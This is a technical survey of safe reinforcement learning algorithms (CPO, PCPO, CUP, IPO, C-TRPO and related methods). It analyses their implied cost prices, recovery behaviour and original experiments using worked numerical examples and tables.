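1. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates $g$, $b$, $H$ and $\Delta$ from the data.
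2. It checks whether any step inside the trust region would meet the linear version of the limit.
3. If so, it solves the dual for $\mu$ and $\nu$ and computes the step. If not, it computes a recovery step, which only reduces cost.
4. It shortens the step until the policy meets the surrogate constraints as estimated from the data. This is a backtracking line search, and it catches errors from the straight-line approximation.
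5. It discards $\mu$ and $\nu$.

Inverting $H$ would take too much computation for a large network, so the algorithm finds $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with vectors. With one constraint, the dual has a closed-form solution. With several, each update has to solve the dual numerically as a small optimization problem.

CPO steps in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where $g$ is the reward gradient and $b$ is the cost gradient, so $\nu$ is by definition the implied price of the update. The Lagrangian baseline in Achiam and colleagues' experiments uses the same formula, but it carries $\nu$ over from the last update and adjusts it by the constraint violation. CPO instead "computes new dual variables from scratch at each update" (dual variables are multipliers).

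### The price inside the update

In the example, the policy has one parameter, $p$. The reward gradient is 10, the cost gradient is 4, and $H = 1/(p(1-p))$, so a step size of 0.01 allows $p$ to change by at most $\sqrt{0.02\,p(1-p)}$. Suppose the agent initially takes the risk a tenth of the time.

| Update | $p$ before | Highest $p$ in the trust region | $p$ after | Implied price $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
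| 1 | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.311 | 0.250 | 2.5 |

For the first three updates, the policy cannot reach the cost limit in one step, so each update is the same as if there were no cost. At the fourth, the policy reaches the limit before the edge of the trust region, and the implied price jumps from 0 to 2.5, the shadow price of the whole problem. The policy settles at $p = 0.25$ without ever exceeding the limit. On the same problem, an ordinary learned multiplier made the policy cycle endlessly between never taking the risk and always taking it.

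The limit, and not the price, determines where $p$ stops, because at $\nu = 2.5$ the direction $g - \nu b$ is zero.

With more than one parameter, the implied price also depends on how far the policy is from its limit. When the constraint binds inside an update, the solution is

$$\nu = \frac{g^\top H^{-1} b + \mu\,\Delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}.$$

Suppose the policy in the example had a second parameter that adds reward at a rate of 3 and doesn't affect cost, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1.

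| Current cost (limit 1) | Implied price $\nu$ |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.93 |
| 1.39 | 5.79 |
| 1.5 | no solution; recovery step |

The term $\mu\Delta$ acts like the proportional term in PID control. CPO doesn't need an integral term to find the long-run shadow price, because the other term in the numerator gives it directly from the two gradients. At the best policy, the ratio of these gradients is the shadow price.

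The drawback is that CPO calculates $\nu$ from a single batch of data, so an error in that batch's gradients directly affects both $\nu$ and the policy step. A learned multiplier reflects the violations of many batches, which makes it slow to adjust but also averages out noise.

### Recovery and safety margins

As the cost in the table approaches 1.4, the price grows without limit. Beyond that point no step within the trust region brings the policy back to the limit, and CPO takes the recovery step

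$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

The recovery step does not use the reward gradient. Achiam and colleagues justify its direction as the one the ordinary update approaches as the overlap between the trust region and the allowed set shrinks to nothing. The price on cost is then infinite, so no amount of reward can offset any amount of cost. In the one-parameter example, an agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ takes three recovery steps, to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. The limit is then within reach of an ordinary update, which has a price of 2.5 and takes $p$ to 0.25.

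CPO also has a safety margin called cost shaping. The algorithm constrains the sum of the true cost and the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A second neural network learns to predict that probability during training. The agent therefore incurs some cost as it approaches a dangerous area, which gives the algorithm a smoother signal than a cost that appears only on entry. In effect, the margin tightens the limit by an amount that depends on how good the predictions are.

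Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticize CPO's recovery because the agent learns nothing about the task from the runs it spends getting back to the limit. They also criticize CPO's approximation error, the computation needed to work with $H$, and the difficulty of handling several constraints.

Recovery does more lasting damage when the limit is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give a two-state example. The agent earns reward by moving from the first state to the second, where one action is harmful and another is safe. The best policy always moves and then acts safely, earning full reward without harm. A policy that starts by choosing at random in both states causes some harm, so CPO begins with recovery steps. These make the agent act more safely in the second state, but they also make it go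 there less often, since that reduces harm too. Wagner and colleagues show that no later update raises the probability of going there above its starting value, so an agent that initially moves half the time can never earn more than half the available reward.

Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. CPO corresponds to a fraction of 1. For any smaller fraction, they prove that the exact version of the update converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, in any finite problem. The practical version mixes a pure reward step with a pure cost step, using a weight that it recomputes at each update, so it too has an implied price. So when all cost is forbidden, training with a finite price can lead to a better policy than training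 with an infinite price, and the final policy still has zero cost.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on Circle, the running task described earlier, and on Gather, in which a robot gets a reward of 10 for each green apple and a cost of 1 for each red bomb. The robots were a simple point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a humanoid. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather, where 0.1 means roughly one bomb in ten runs. They trained with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

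The main comparison was with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region and line search as CPO and started its multiplier at 0. In all five combinations of task and robot, CPO brought the cost close to its limit and kept it there, and with the point mass it followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit but often overshot or undershot on the way because its multiplier lagged behind the correct value. With the ant in Circle, for example, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The correct multiplier then rose faster than the stored one could follow, and the cost spiked.

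Starting the multiplier high did not solve the problem. Achiam and colleagues also tried a starting value of 1000 with the point mass, which kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward. They add that a high starting value wouldn't have helped the ant, because the multiplier could have fallen again before the ant learned to run. Fixed penalties did no better. Achiam and colleagues tried a penalty of 50 in addition to the penalties of 1 and 5 that failed with the ant in Circle.

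These results support CPO's central claim that a freshly computed multiplier avoids the lag of a stored one. They are weaker evidence about Lagrangian methods in general, because the baseline used the plain update, at the better of two step sizes, and PID control came three years later. The learning curves show the shaped cost, which the algorithms were constraining, for every combination of agent and task except the point mass in Gather. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

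CPO also needed some tuning. It spares the engineer from choosing a step size for the multiplier, as Achiam and colleagues argue, but with the two larger robots they had to adjust how it estimates cost advantages. The default setting greatly overestimated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, and they found a better one by search.

### Primal or primal-dual?

Researchers disagree about whether CPO is a primal or a primal-dual method. Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, call it primal-dual and reserve "primal" for methods that enforce constraints without dual variables. Zhang and colleagues call it primal, as do Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. More recent papers use neither label. Belouadah and colleagues put CPO in a separate group of second-order trust-region methods, and Wagner and colleagues group it with projection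 methods.

Whether CPO is a primal or a primal-dual method is disputed. It uses a dual variable in every ordinary update, so it isn't primal in the sense of Xu and colleagues. But they also describe primal-dual algorithms as generally alternating between a policy update and a gradient step on the dual variables. CPO never takes such a gradient step, so its multiplier has no starting value, step size or history.

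CPO is a primal method if that means a method that stores no multiplier. This classification helps predict its behavior, because lag and overshoot depend on whether a multiplier is stored. But it is misleading about whether CPO weighs reward against harm, because CPO does so explicitly whenever a step could reach the limit.

The same is true of methods that build on CPO's solver. C-TRPO, a related method from *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), shapes the trust region with an added term for the limit. Its update approaches CPO's as the weight on that term goes to zero.

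### Limiting the chance of a bad run

Because CPO limits only the average cost, the best policy in the example can incur a cost of 4 in a quarter of its runs. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) keeps CPO's approach but changes the constraint, requiring that the total cost of a run exceed a threshold $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Tangri and Calliess first called this method VaR-CPO and later renamed it Canary.

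That probability has no convenient gradient, since a run either exceeds the threshold or doesn't. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability using only the mean $m$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. As long as the mean is below the threshold, it is enough to require

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Bigr)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - m)^2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold has to be at least $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ standard deviations above the mean. If the costs followed a bell curve, 1.6 would be enough. Cantelli's inequality is very conservative because it has to hold for every distribution. In the example, with a threshold of 1, the agent could take the risk 5 percent of the time and still meet the original requirement. Cantelli's condition allows only 0.3 percent, which reduces the reward from 0.5 to 0.03.

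To estimate the variance, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the run to the state. The square of the total cost can then be written as a sum over steps, in which each new unit of cost has a weight that rises with the cost already incurred. Harm therefore counts more in a run that is already going badly, which a limit on the average cannot express. CPO's solver still computes a multiplier for each update and discards it, as before. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier descendant of CPO, also constrains a mean plus a multiple of a variance, but applies it to the worst single step of a run.

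Cantelli's condition does not apply once the mean is above the threshold. The first version of the method then falls back on CPO's ordinary limit on the mean. The revised version keeps the predicted mean below the threshold whenever the trust region contains such a policy, and otherwise takes the step that lowers the mean most. The worst-case bound carries over from CPO, but one of its terms grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the square, so it is even looser for long tasks.

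Tangri and Calliess tested the first version with five seeds on two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake by stepping on snow or ice. Each snow tile has a cost of 2. Each ice tile has a cost of 0.5, plus a 10 percent chance of a slip that adds 10. Ice therefore has a lower average cost, 1.5, but is riskier. CPO took the icy route, which a limit on average cost permits. The new method was the only one of four to switch entirely to snow, and the agent still reached the goal.

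In the other task, a four-legged robot learns to run on a limited battery, which it may drain in at most 10 percent of attempts. With a large battery, the new method never drained it during training, while CPO and a Lagrangian method for tail risk did. With a small battery, which the untrained robot tended to drain, the new method was the only one that controlled energy use and still learned to run well.

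The comparison with CPO on the battery task is not quite equal, because the new method received the energy used at every step, while CPO received a cost only when the battery ran out. Tangri and Calliess regard this as an advantage of their approach. The revised paper explains that if 1 percent of 1,000 runs exceed the threshold, a method that only counts failures has about 10 informative runs to learn from, while one that uses the mean and variance can learn from every run with any cost. Still, part of the improvement may come from the richer signal and not from the new constraint. The new method drained the battery in none of the runs, although 10 percent was allowed, as one would expect from a condition as cautious as Cantelli's.

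## Projection methods: take the reward step, then return to the allowed set

CPO looks for one step that raises reward, meets the cost limit and stays inside the trust region. When no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO only reduces cost until one can. PCPO, introduced by Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead takes the best step for reward alone and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

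The agent never runs the intermediate policy between the reward step and the projection. Both steps are calculations on data from the current policy, so taking the reward step first doesn't in itself cause any harm.

### The two steps

The notation is the same as for CPO, with $g$ and $b$ as the gradients of reward and cost and $\Delta$ as the current violation. The first step maximizes $g^\top x$ inside the trust region and ignores cost. Its solution is

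$$\hat{x} = \tau H^{-1} g, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}.$$

The second step finds the closest point to $\hat{x}$ that meets the linear version of the limit:

$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 (x - \hat{x})^\top M (x - \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta + b^\top x \le 0.$$

The matrix $M$ determines what "closest" means. With $M = H$ the distance approximates the KL divergence between policies, and with $M$ equal to the identity matrix it is the ordinary Euclidean distance between parameters. Either way, the complete update has a closed form:

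$$x = \tau H^{-1} g - \kappa M^{-1} b, \qquad \kappa = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\tau\, b^\top H^{-1} g + \Delta}{b^\top M^{-1} b}\right).$$

The numerator of $\kappa$ is the violation that the algorithm predicts after the reward step. If the numerator is negative, $\kappa$ is zero and the algorithm leaves the reward step unchanged. Otherwise $\kappa$ is just large enough to cancel the predicted violation.

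Yang and colleagues present PCPO as a way to avoid adjusting a weight on the constraint, but their derivation obtains $\kappa$ from the KKT conditions of the second step, where it is the multiplier on the cost limit. PCPO recomputes $\kappa$ at every update and then discards it, so PCPO is a primal method in the same sense as CPO.

### The price of returning

The coefficient $\kappa$ is not yet an exchange rate, because its size depends on how long the reward step was. Dividing by $\tau$ removes that dependence. With the KL distance, the update is $x = \tau H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where

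$$\nu = \frac{\kappa}{\tau} = \frac{b^\top H^{-1} g + \Delta/\tau}{b^\top H^{-1} b}$$

whenever the projection is active. This is the implied price of a PCPO update. It is CPO's formula with $1/\tau$ in place of the trust-region multiplier $\mu$, so the two methods have the same price when the policy is exactly at its limit.

In the running example, that point is $p = 0.25$. The reward gradient there is 10, so a reward step of length $s$ gives it a weight of $s/10$. The cost gradient is 4, so the step would raise the cost by $4s$, and cancelling that increase takes a weight of $s/4$ on the cost gradient. The cost weight is 2.5 times the reward weight for any $s$, and 2.5 is the shadow price. With $\delta = 0.01$, the calculation raises $p$ to 0.311 and then returns it to 0.25.

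The methods differ away from the limit. The table uses the earlier variant of the example, in which a second, harmless parameter adds reward at a rate of 3 and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1.

| Current cost (limit 1) | Price, CPO | Price, PCPO | Harmless parameter, CPO | Harmless parameter, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.029 | +0.029 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 | 1.19 | +0.087 | +0.029 |
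| 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.100 | +0.029 |
| 1.2 | 2.93 | 3.81 | +0.087 | +0.029 |
| 1.39 | 5.79 | 5.04 | +0.022 | +0.029 |
| 1.5 | infinite (recovery) | 5.76 | 0 | +0.029 |

PCPO's price rises linearly with the violation and stays finite, so the agent keeps learning the harmless skill while it recovers. The drawback is that when the policy is exactly at the limit, PCPO makes less than a third of CPO's useful progress. CPO uses the whole trust region to change the harmless parameter, while most of PCPO's reward step goes to a change that the projection then cancels.

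### Two distances, two resting points

The choice of distance affects where training ends. PCPO stops changing the policy at the constraint limit when the return step exactly undoes the reward step. With the KL distance, this happens when $g = \nu b$, which is the usual optimality condition. With the Euclidean distance, the reward step includes the factor $H^{-1}$ and the return step doesn't, so the two cancel when $H^{-1}g$ is proportional to $b$, which can happen at a policy where $g$ and $b$ point in different directions.

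Suppose an agent has two risky activities, which it pursues at levels $p_1$ and $p_2$. The reward is $20p_1 - 40p_1^2 + 20p_2 - 40p_2^2$, the cost is $4p_1 + 4p_2$, and the limit is 1. The best policy splits the permitted cost evenly, with both levels at 0.125 and a reward of 3.75. The reward gradient there is $(10, 10)$ and the cost gradient is $(4, 4)$, so the shadow price is again 2.5.

Now let $H$ have diagonal entries $\tfrac14$ and 1, so $p_1$ affects the action probabilities less than $p_2$ does. From the best policy, the reward step is $\tau(40, 10)$. The KL projection subtracts $2.5\tau(16, 4)$, which cancels the step, so the policy stays where it is. The Euclidean projection subtracts $25\tau$ from both entries and leaves $\tau(15, -15)$, so the policy moves away from the optimum.

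It stops at $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, with a reward of 3.3. One more unit of cost would add 1 unit of reward through the first activity and 4 through the second. Shifting some of the cost from the first activity to the second would therefore raise the reward without increasing the total cost. No single price is consistent with this policy, although every update that led to it had a well-defined coefficient $\kappa$.

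Yang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the same two resting conditions and derives them correctly. The theorem also states that each Euclidean update improves the reward if the steps are small and no singular value of $H$ exceeds 1. The example meets both requirements, but the first update away from the best policy can only lower the reward. The error is in the last part of the proof, which requires the gain $g^\top x$ to be at least as large as $g^\top H^{-1} x$. The proof splits $g^\top H^{-1} x$ into components along the principal directions of $H$ and treats them as if they all had the same sign. Their signs differ in the example, where the weighted sum $g^\top H^{-1} x$ is $450\tau$ and the true first-order gain $g^\top x$ is zero.

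Their two-dimensional illustration maximizes $5x_1^2 - x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$ and lists three boundary points where the KL version supposedly stops. Only $(0.25, -1.25)$ satisfies the condition on the ratio of gradients, and it has the lowest reward on the whole boundary. The condition is necessary for a best policy but doesn't guarantee one.

In *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, Thomas, Dabney and colleagues had already identified the mismatch between the two steps. They prove that when the reward step follows the natural gradient, $H^{-1}g$, projecting with the matching distance leaves the correct resting points unchanged. They also point out that a Euclidean projection can lead to the worst allowed policy in some problems. In a simulation of a human arm whose muscles respond to electrical stimulation, the matching projection ended with a higher average return than the Euclidean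 one over ten runs of a million episodes each.

In that work, the designers specified the allowed set in advance as a region of controller settings, so projection guaranteed that the controller stayed inside it. PCPO has to estimate its allowed set from data, so it can only bound the error.

### How far one update can overshoot

Yang and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within its limit, the next policy's cost has the same worst-case bound as under CPO. This is because projecting onto a convex set cannot move a point further from anything already in the set. The current policy is in the set, so the new policy stays within the trust region.

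That argument fails if the current policy is over the limit, because the projection may have to travel a long way. The bound for this case replaces the $\delta$ in CPO's formula with

$$\delta + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\, b^\top H^{-1} b},$$

where the added term is approximately the KL divergence between the current policy and the nearest one that meets the limit. The proof drops some terms on the grounds that the step and the violation are small, so this second bound is itself approximate.

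In the example, an agent at $p = 0.5$ has a cost of 2, and the added term is 0.125, compared with a $\delta$ of 0.01. PCPO moves the agent to $p = 0.25$ in one update, at an implied price of 11.3, while CPO needed four updates to cover the same distance. PCPO returns faster because the trust region limits only its reward step. Such a large move is safe here because the cost is linear in $p$. With a neural network, it would rely on a linear prediction well outside the region where that prediction can be expected to be accurate.

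Like CPO's bound, these are too loose to be much comfort, even at the small step size that Yang and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues say an advantage of PCPO is that it needs no line search to check each step. But the OmniSafe software library's documentation page for the method, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, shows code that passes the projected step through CPO's search routine before accepting it.

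For several constraints, Yang and colleagues propose alternating projection, which moves the policy onto each constraint's allowed set in turn. The resulting policy meets all the constraints but isn't necessarily the nearest one that does. Suppose the constraints are $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and the reward step leads to $(1, 0.5)$. The nearest allowed point is $(0, 0)$. Projecting onto the second constraint and then the first gives $(0, -0.25)$, and the opposite order gives $(-0.25, 0.25)$. Each projection has its own coefficient, so the implied prices also depend on the order.

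### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks. Two were Circle and Gather, from the CPO experiments, each with a point mass and a four-legged ant. The other two were traffic problems with fairness limits. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers self-driving cars through a merge and should not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. They ran each method five times per task.

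The baselines were CPO, a learned multiplier, a fixed multiplier, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which is PCPO's first step alone and ignores the constraint. The main reported result is that PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 percent more reward than "state-of-the-art methods".

Yang and colleagues give no formula for these averages. They report 66 times less violation than CPO on Circle and 15 times less on Gather, both with the point mass and at equal reward, and 5.42 times less on Bottleneck. Even if the other three ratios were zero, a plain average over the six combinations of task and agent would exceed 14, so the 3.5 must come from some other calculation. A ratio of violations is also unstable when the smaller number is close to zero, so the finding that their method violates constraints less than CPO is more reliable than the reported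 size of the difference.

The comparison with CPO also depends on the step size. Yang and colleagues ran all methods with a $\delta$ of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in Achiam and colleagues' experiments. A small trust region slows CPO's return to the allowed set but not PCPO's. At this setting, CPO would take about 37 updates to bring the example from $p = 0.5$ to its limit, while PCPO would still take one. Yang and colleagues also left out CPO's cost shaping, the safety margin based on predicted danger.

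The evidence on learned multipliers is thinner. The paper shows results for a learned-multiplier baseline only on the two point-mass tasks, where it increased reward too slowly and its cost fluctuated, especially in Circle. This is the familiar lag in the multiplier, and the baseline again used the plain multiplier update.

Neither distance measure was best throughout. The Euclidean version generally kept constraint values lower, but its reward fluctuated more. When Yang and colleagues set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area, only the KL version met the constraint with the highest reward, and the Euclidean version settled on a poor policy in Gather. On Grid, the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to the conjugate gradient method, which computed $H^{-1}b$ inaccurately because $H$ was close to singular. Increasing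 its iterations from 10 to 20 reduced both the error and the violations.

### The learned multiplier returns

The difficulty of working with $H$ motivated a different group to develop a successor, CUP (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*). CUP keeps the two steps but carries out both by ordinary gradient descent, without $H$ or linear approximations of reward and cost. The first step maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The second looks for the policy closest to the result of the first, among those whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for error, is within the limit.

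Without the linear approximation, the projection has no closed-form solution. CUP therefore minimizes the KL divergence from the intermediate policy plus $\nu$ times the predicted violation, and updates $\nu$ by the ordinary Lagrangian rule. Because CUP stores $\nu$ between updates, it is in substance a primal-dual method, despite its projection form, and nothing in its design rules out the lag that a stored multiplier causes. Its $\nu$ corresponds to PCPO's $\kappa$. Both weigh cost against distance, not directly against reward, so converting either to an exchange rate between cost and reward requires the size of the reward step. Yang, Ji and colleagues plot $\nu$ during training and read a high value as a sign that a task is difficult to do safely, much as an economist would read a shadow price.

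CUP performed well even though it stores a multiplier. On five simulated robots, with ten seeds each, it was the only one of six methods whose average cost over the last 500 iterations was within the limit on every task, and it had the highest reward on four. On Hopper, for example, it earned a reward of 2,026 at a cost of 80.0 against a limit of 83, while PPO with an ordinary multiplier earned 1,010 at a cost of 83.3. PCPO exceeded the limit on four of the five tasks. CUP's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because its worst-case excess over the limit generally contains a factor that grows with the number of states.

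FOCOPS, an earlier two-step method, also relies on a multiplier for cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (2020)* introduced the method and reports that the multipliers "play a key role". FOCOPS first finds the best policy that satisfies the constraints, whether or not the network can represent it. It then looks for the nearest policy the network can represent, so it projects onto the set of representable policies rather than the allowed set. The designer can cap the multiplier, but removing the cap lowered performance by only 0.3 percent on average compared with the best cap setting.

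*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), by contrast, generates candidate parameter changes and evaluates the safety of each. It picks the combination of candidates closest to the unconstrained update that meets a cautious estimate of the safety condition. Leaving the parameters unchanged is always an option, and the projected update is never longer than the original one. The method stores no multiplier and needs no formula for the gradient of the safety condition. But it measures closeness by Euclidean distance, so Thomas and colleagues' warning applies whenever the unconstrained update is a natural gradient step.

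## Interior-point and fixed-penalty methods

In CPO and the projection methods, cost has no effect on an update until the step would cross the limit. Interior-point methods add a term that makes cost affect updates earlier, and more strongly as the policy nears the limit. Fixed-penalty methods apply no penalty within the limit and a penalty proportional to the excess beyond it. Both turn the constrained problem into an ordinary maximization, which most of them solve with a standard optimizer, without the matrix $H$.

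### A barrier inside the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced Interior-point Policy Optimization. It starts from PPO, whose clipped objective estimates a new policy's reward from the old policy's data and gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent. IPO adds the logarithm of the slack, the distance between the cost and its limit:

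$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\,\log\bigl(d - J_C(\pi)\bigr),$$

where $J_R$ stands for the clipped objective and $t$ is a positive setting. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity. A larger $t$ keeps this barrier nearly flat until the policy is very close to the limit.

The gradient of the objective shows the implied price. With $g$ and $b$ as the gradients of reward and cost, it is

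$$g - \frac{1}{t\,(d - J_C)}\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nu = \frac{1}{t \times \text{slack}}.$$

In the running example, the price rises as the slack shrinks.

| $p$ | Slack | Implied price, $t = 20$ | Implied price, $t = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.245 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.248 | 0.008 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.2495 | 0.002 | 25 | 10 |

Training stops where the price reaches 2.5, because the reward gradient then cancels the cost gradient multiplied by the price. With $t = 20$ it stops at $p = 0.245$, with a slack of 0.02, and with $t = 50$ at $p = 0.248$, with a slack of 0.008. IPO therefore finds the shadow price without storing a multiplier, by leaving exactly enough slack for the formula to produce it.

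The price where the policy stops matches the shadow price exactly because reward and cost are linear in the example. In a nonlinear problem, the policy stops at a cost slightly below the limit, and the price there is the shadow price the problem would have if that cost were the limit.

Leaving slack unused reduces the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $m/t$, where $m$ is the number of constraints. Their proof treats $1/(t \times \text{slack})$ as a multiplier and uses the fact that every multiplier gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward. For one constraint, the bound is the policy's reward plus the multiplier times the slack, and that product is always $1/t$. In the example with $t = 20$, the policy gets 2.45 and the best feasible reward equals the bound of 2.5, so the loss is the full 0.05. The proof assumes that a policy with zero gradient maximizes the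 Lagrangian, which is true in the example but not guaranteed for a neural network. The theorem also covers only the clipped objective of a single update.

The barrier also changes complementary slackness. The price times the slack is always $1/t$ instead of zero, so even a limit the agent has not reached has a positive price. If the limit in the example were 5 and the agent always took the risk, the price would still be 0.05 at $t = 20$.

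Liu and colleagues showed this effect in Gather, the task with apples and bombs, by loosening the limit to an average of one bomb per run. IPO and CPO both earned almost as much as their unconstrained counterparts, but the CPO agent hit about 1 bomb per run and the IPO agent about 0.25. They conclude that CPO always pushes its cost up to the limit. A simpler explanation is that CPO's price is zero below the limit, so its update doesn't discourage harm that the limit permits.

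### Starting outside, noise and the choice of $t$

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so IPO has no objective for a policy that is over its limit. At $p = 0.5$ in the example, the slack is −1. A program that applied the gradient formula anyway would get a price of −0.05 and push the cost higher. Zhang and colleagues criticize IPO for this because an untrained policy is often over the limit and would need a separate recovery procedure. IPO's published algorithm has none, although an untrained policy in Gather hits about 0.8 bombs per run and the limit in the main experiments was 0.1.

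Noise causes a similar problem for policies inside the limit. At $p = 0.245$, a single run has a cost of either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 1.72. The average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.054, nearly three times the slack of 0.02 that IPO leaves at $t = 20$. In more than a third of such batches, the estimated cost would be at or over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. A smaller error, such as estimating the slack as 0.01 instead of 0.02, would double the implied price from 2.5 to 5.

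A smaller $t$ leaves more slack and makes the price less sensitive to noise, but it gives up more reward. Liu and colleagues report that a larger $t$ slows convergence and raises both reward and cost, which lets them find a good value by binary search. They usually start the search at the largest possible discounted reward and need only a few tries, though each try means training a policy. The same value also worked for different limits on the same task.

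In the IPO paper's main comparison, with ten seeds per method, IPO earned more reward at a lower constraint cost than CPO on Gather, Circle and a running task with a speed limit, though CPO converged faster. The baseline with a learned multiplier matched IPO's final policy on Gather but varied more during training. It did worst on Circle, which the paper attributes to a bad starting multiplier and learning rate, both 0.01. IPO also met two constraints at once, on two kinds of harmful object, by adding a logarithmic term for each. It still reached a satisfactory policy when moderate random noise was added to the robot's movements, but the paper does not separately test errors in the cost estimate.

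### Building the barrier into the trust region

IPO's loss of reward comes from adding the barrier to the objective. C-TRPO, the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, leaves the objective alone and puts the barrier into the measure of distance between policies. The distance becomes

$$D_{KL} + \beta D_\phi,$$

where $D_\phi$ grows as a new policy uses up the current policy's slack, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. In the exact version, policies on or over the limit are infinitely far away, so every trust region contains only safe policies. Each update then takes the best reward step within the region, with no separate cost constraint.

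Near the current policy, the new distance replaces the matrix $H$ with

$$H + w\,b\,b^\top, \qquad w = \beta\,\phi''(\text{slack}).$$

The function $\phi$ sets the shape of the barrier. The experiments used $\phi(x) = x\log x$, for which $w = \beta/\text{slack}$. The added term shortens steps in the direction that raises cost and leaves other directions unchanged. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix shows that the update is still proportional to $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, with the implied price

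$$\nu = \frac{w\; b^\top H^{-1} g}{1 + w\; b^\top H^{-1} b}.$$

As the slack shrinks, $w$ grows without bound and the price approaches $b^\top H^{-1}g / b^\top H^{-1}b$, which is also the price in a CPO update when the policy is exactly at its constraint limit.

The table returns to the variant of the example with a second, harmless parameter, and uses $\beta = 1$.

| Current cost (limit 1) | Price, CPO | Price, C-TRPO | Rise in cost, CPO | Rise in cost, C-TRPO |
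|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.38 | 0.383 | 0.051 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.44 | 0.383 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 0.200 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

C-TRPO applies nearly the full price long before the policy reaches the limit. At a cost of 0.6, it changes the harmless parameter by 0.089, compared with 0.029 for CPO, and it approaches the limit much more slowly than CPO does. The setting $\beta$ determines how early the price takes effect. With $\beta = 0.01$, the price at a cost of 0.6 would be 0.71.

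The early price does not bias the final policy. *Embedding Safety into RL* proves that, with infinitely small steps and a sufficiently flexible policy, training that starts strictly inside the allowed set never leaves it and converges to an optimal policy. In the one-parameter example, the slack near the limit shrinks by 2.5 times its own size per unit of training time, where 2.5 is the shadow price. The slack therefore becomes arbitrarily small but never reaches zero.

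With a logarithmic barrier, the slack after a long training time $\tau$ is about $0.4/\tau$. IPO's slack is $0.4/t$, so training C-TRPO for longer has the same effect as raising $t$ in IPO. The solutions of the barrier problem for all values of $t$ form a curve called the central path, which leads from the interior of the allowed set to the constrained optimum. C-TRPO follows this curve to the optimum, whereas IPO stops at the point determined by its value of $t$.

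The practical algorithm takes finite steps and estimates costs, so it can leave the allowed set. With $x \log x$, the estimated distance to the limit is also finite, because the barrier term at the limit is only $\beta$ times the current slack. Once the slack is small enough, one update can reach the limit, and a small error in the cost estimate can then put the policy over it. When that happens, C-TRPO switches to a recovery phase that only reduces cost, as in CPO. Recovery continues until the cost is below 80 percent of the limit, which keeps the policy from hovering near the limit.

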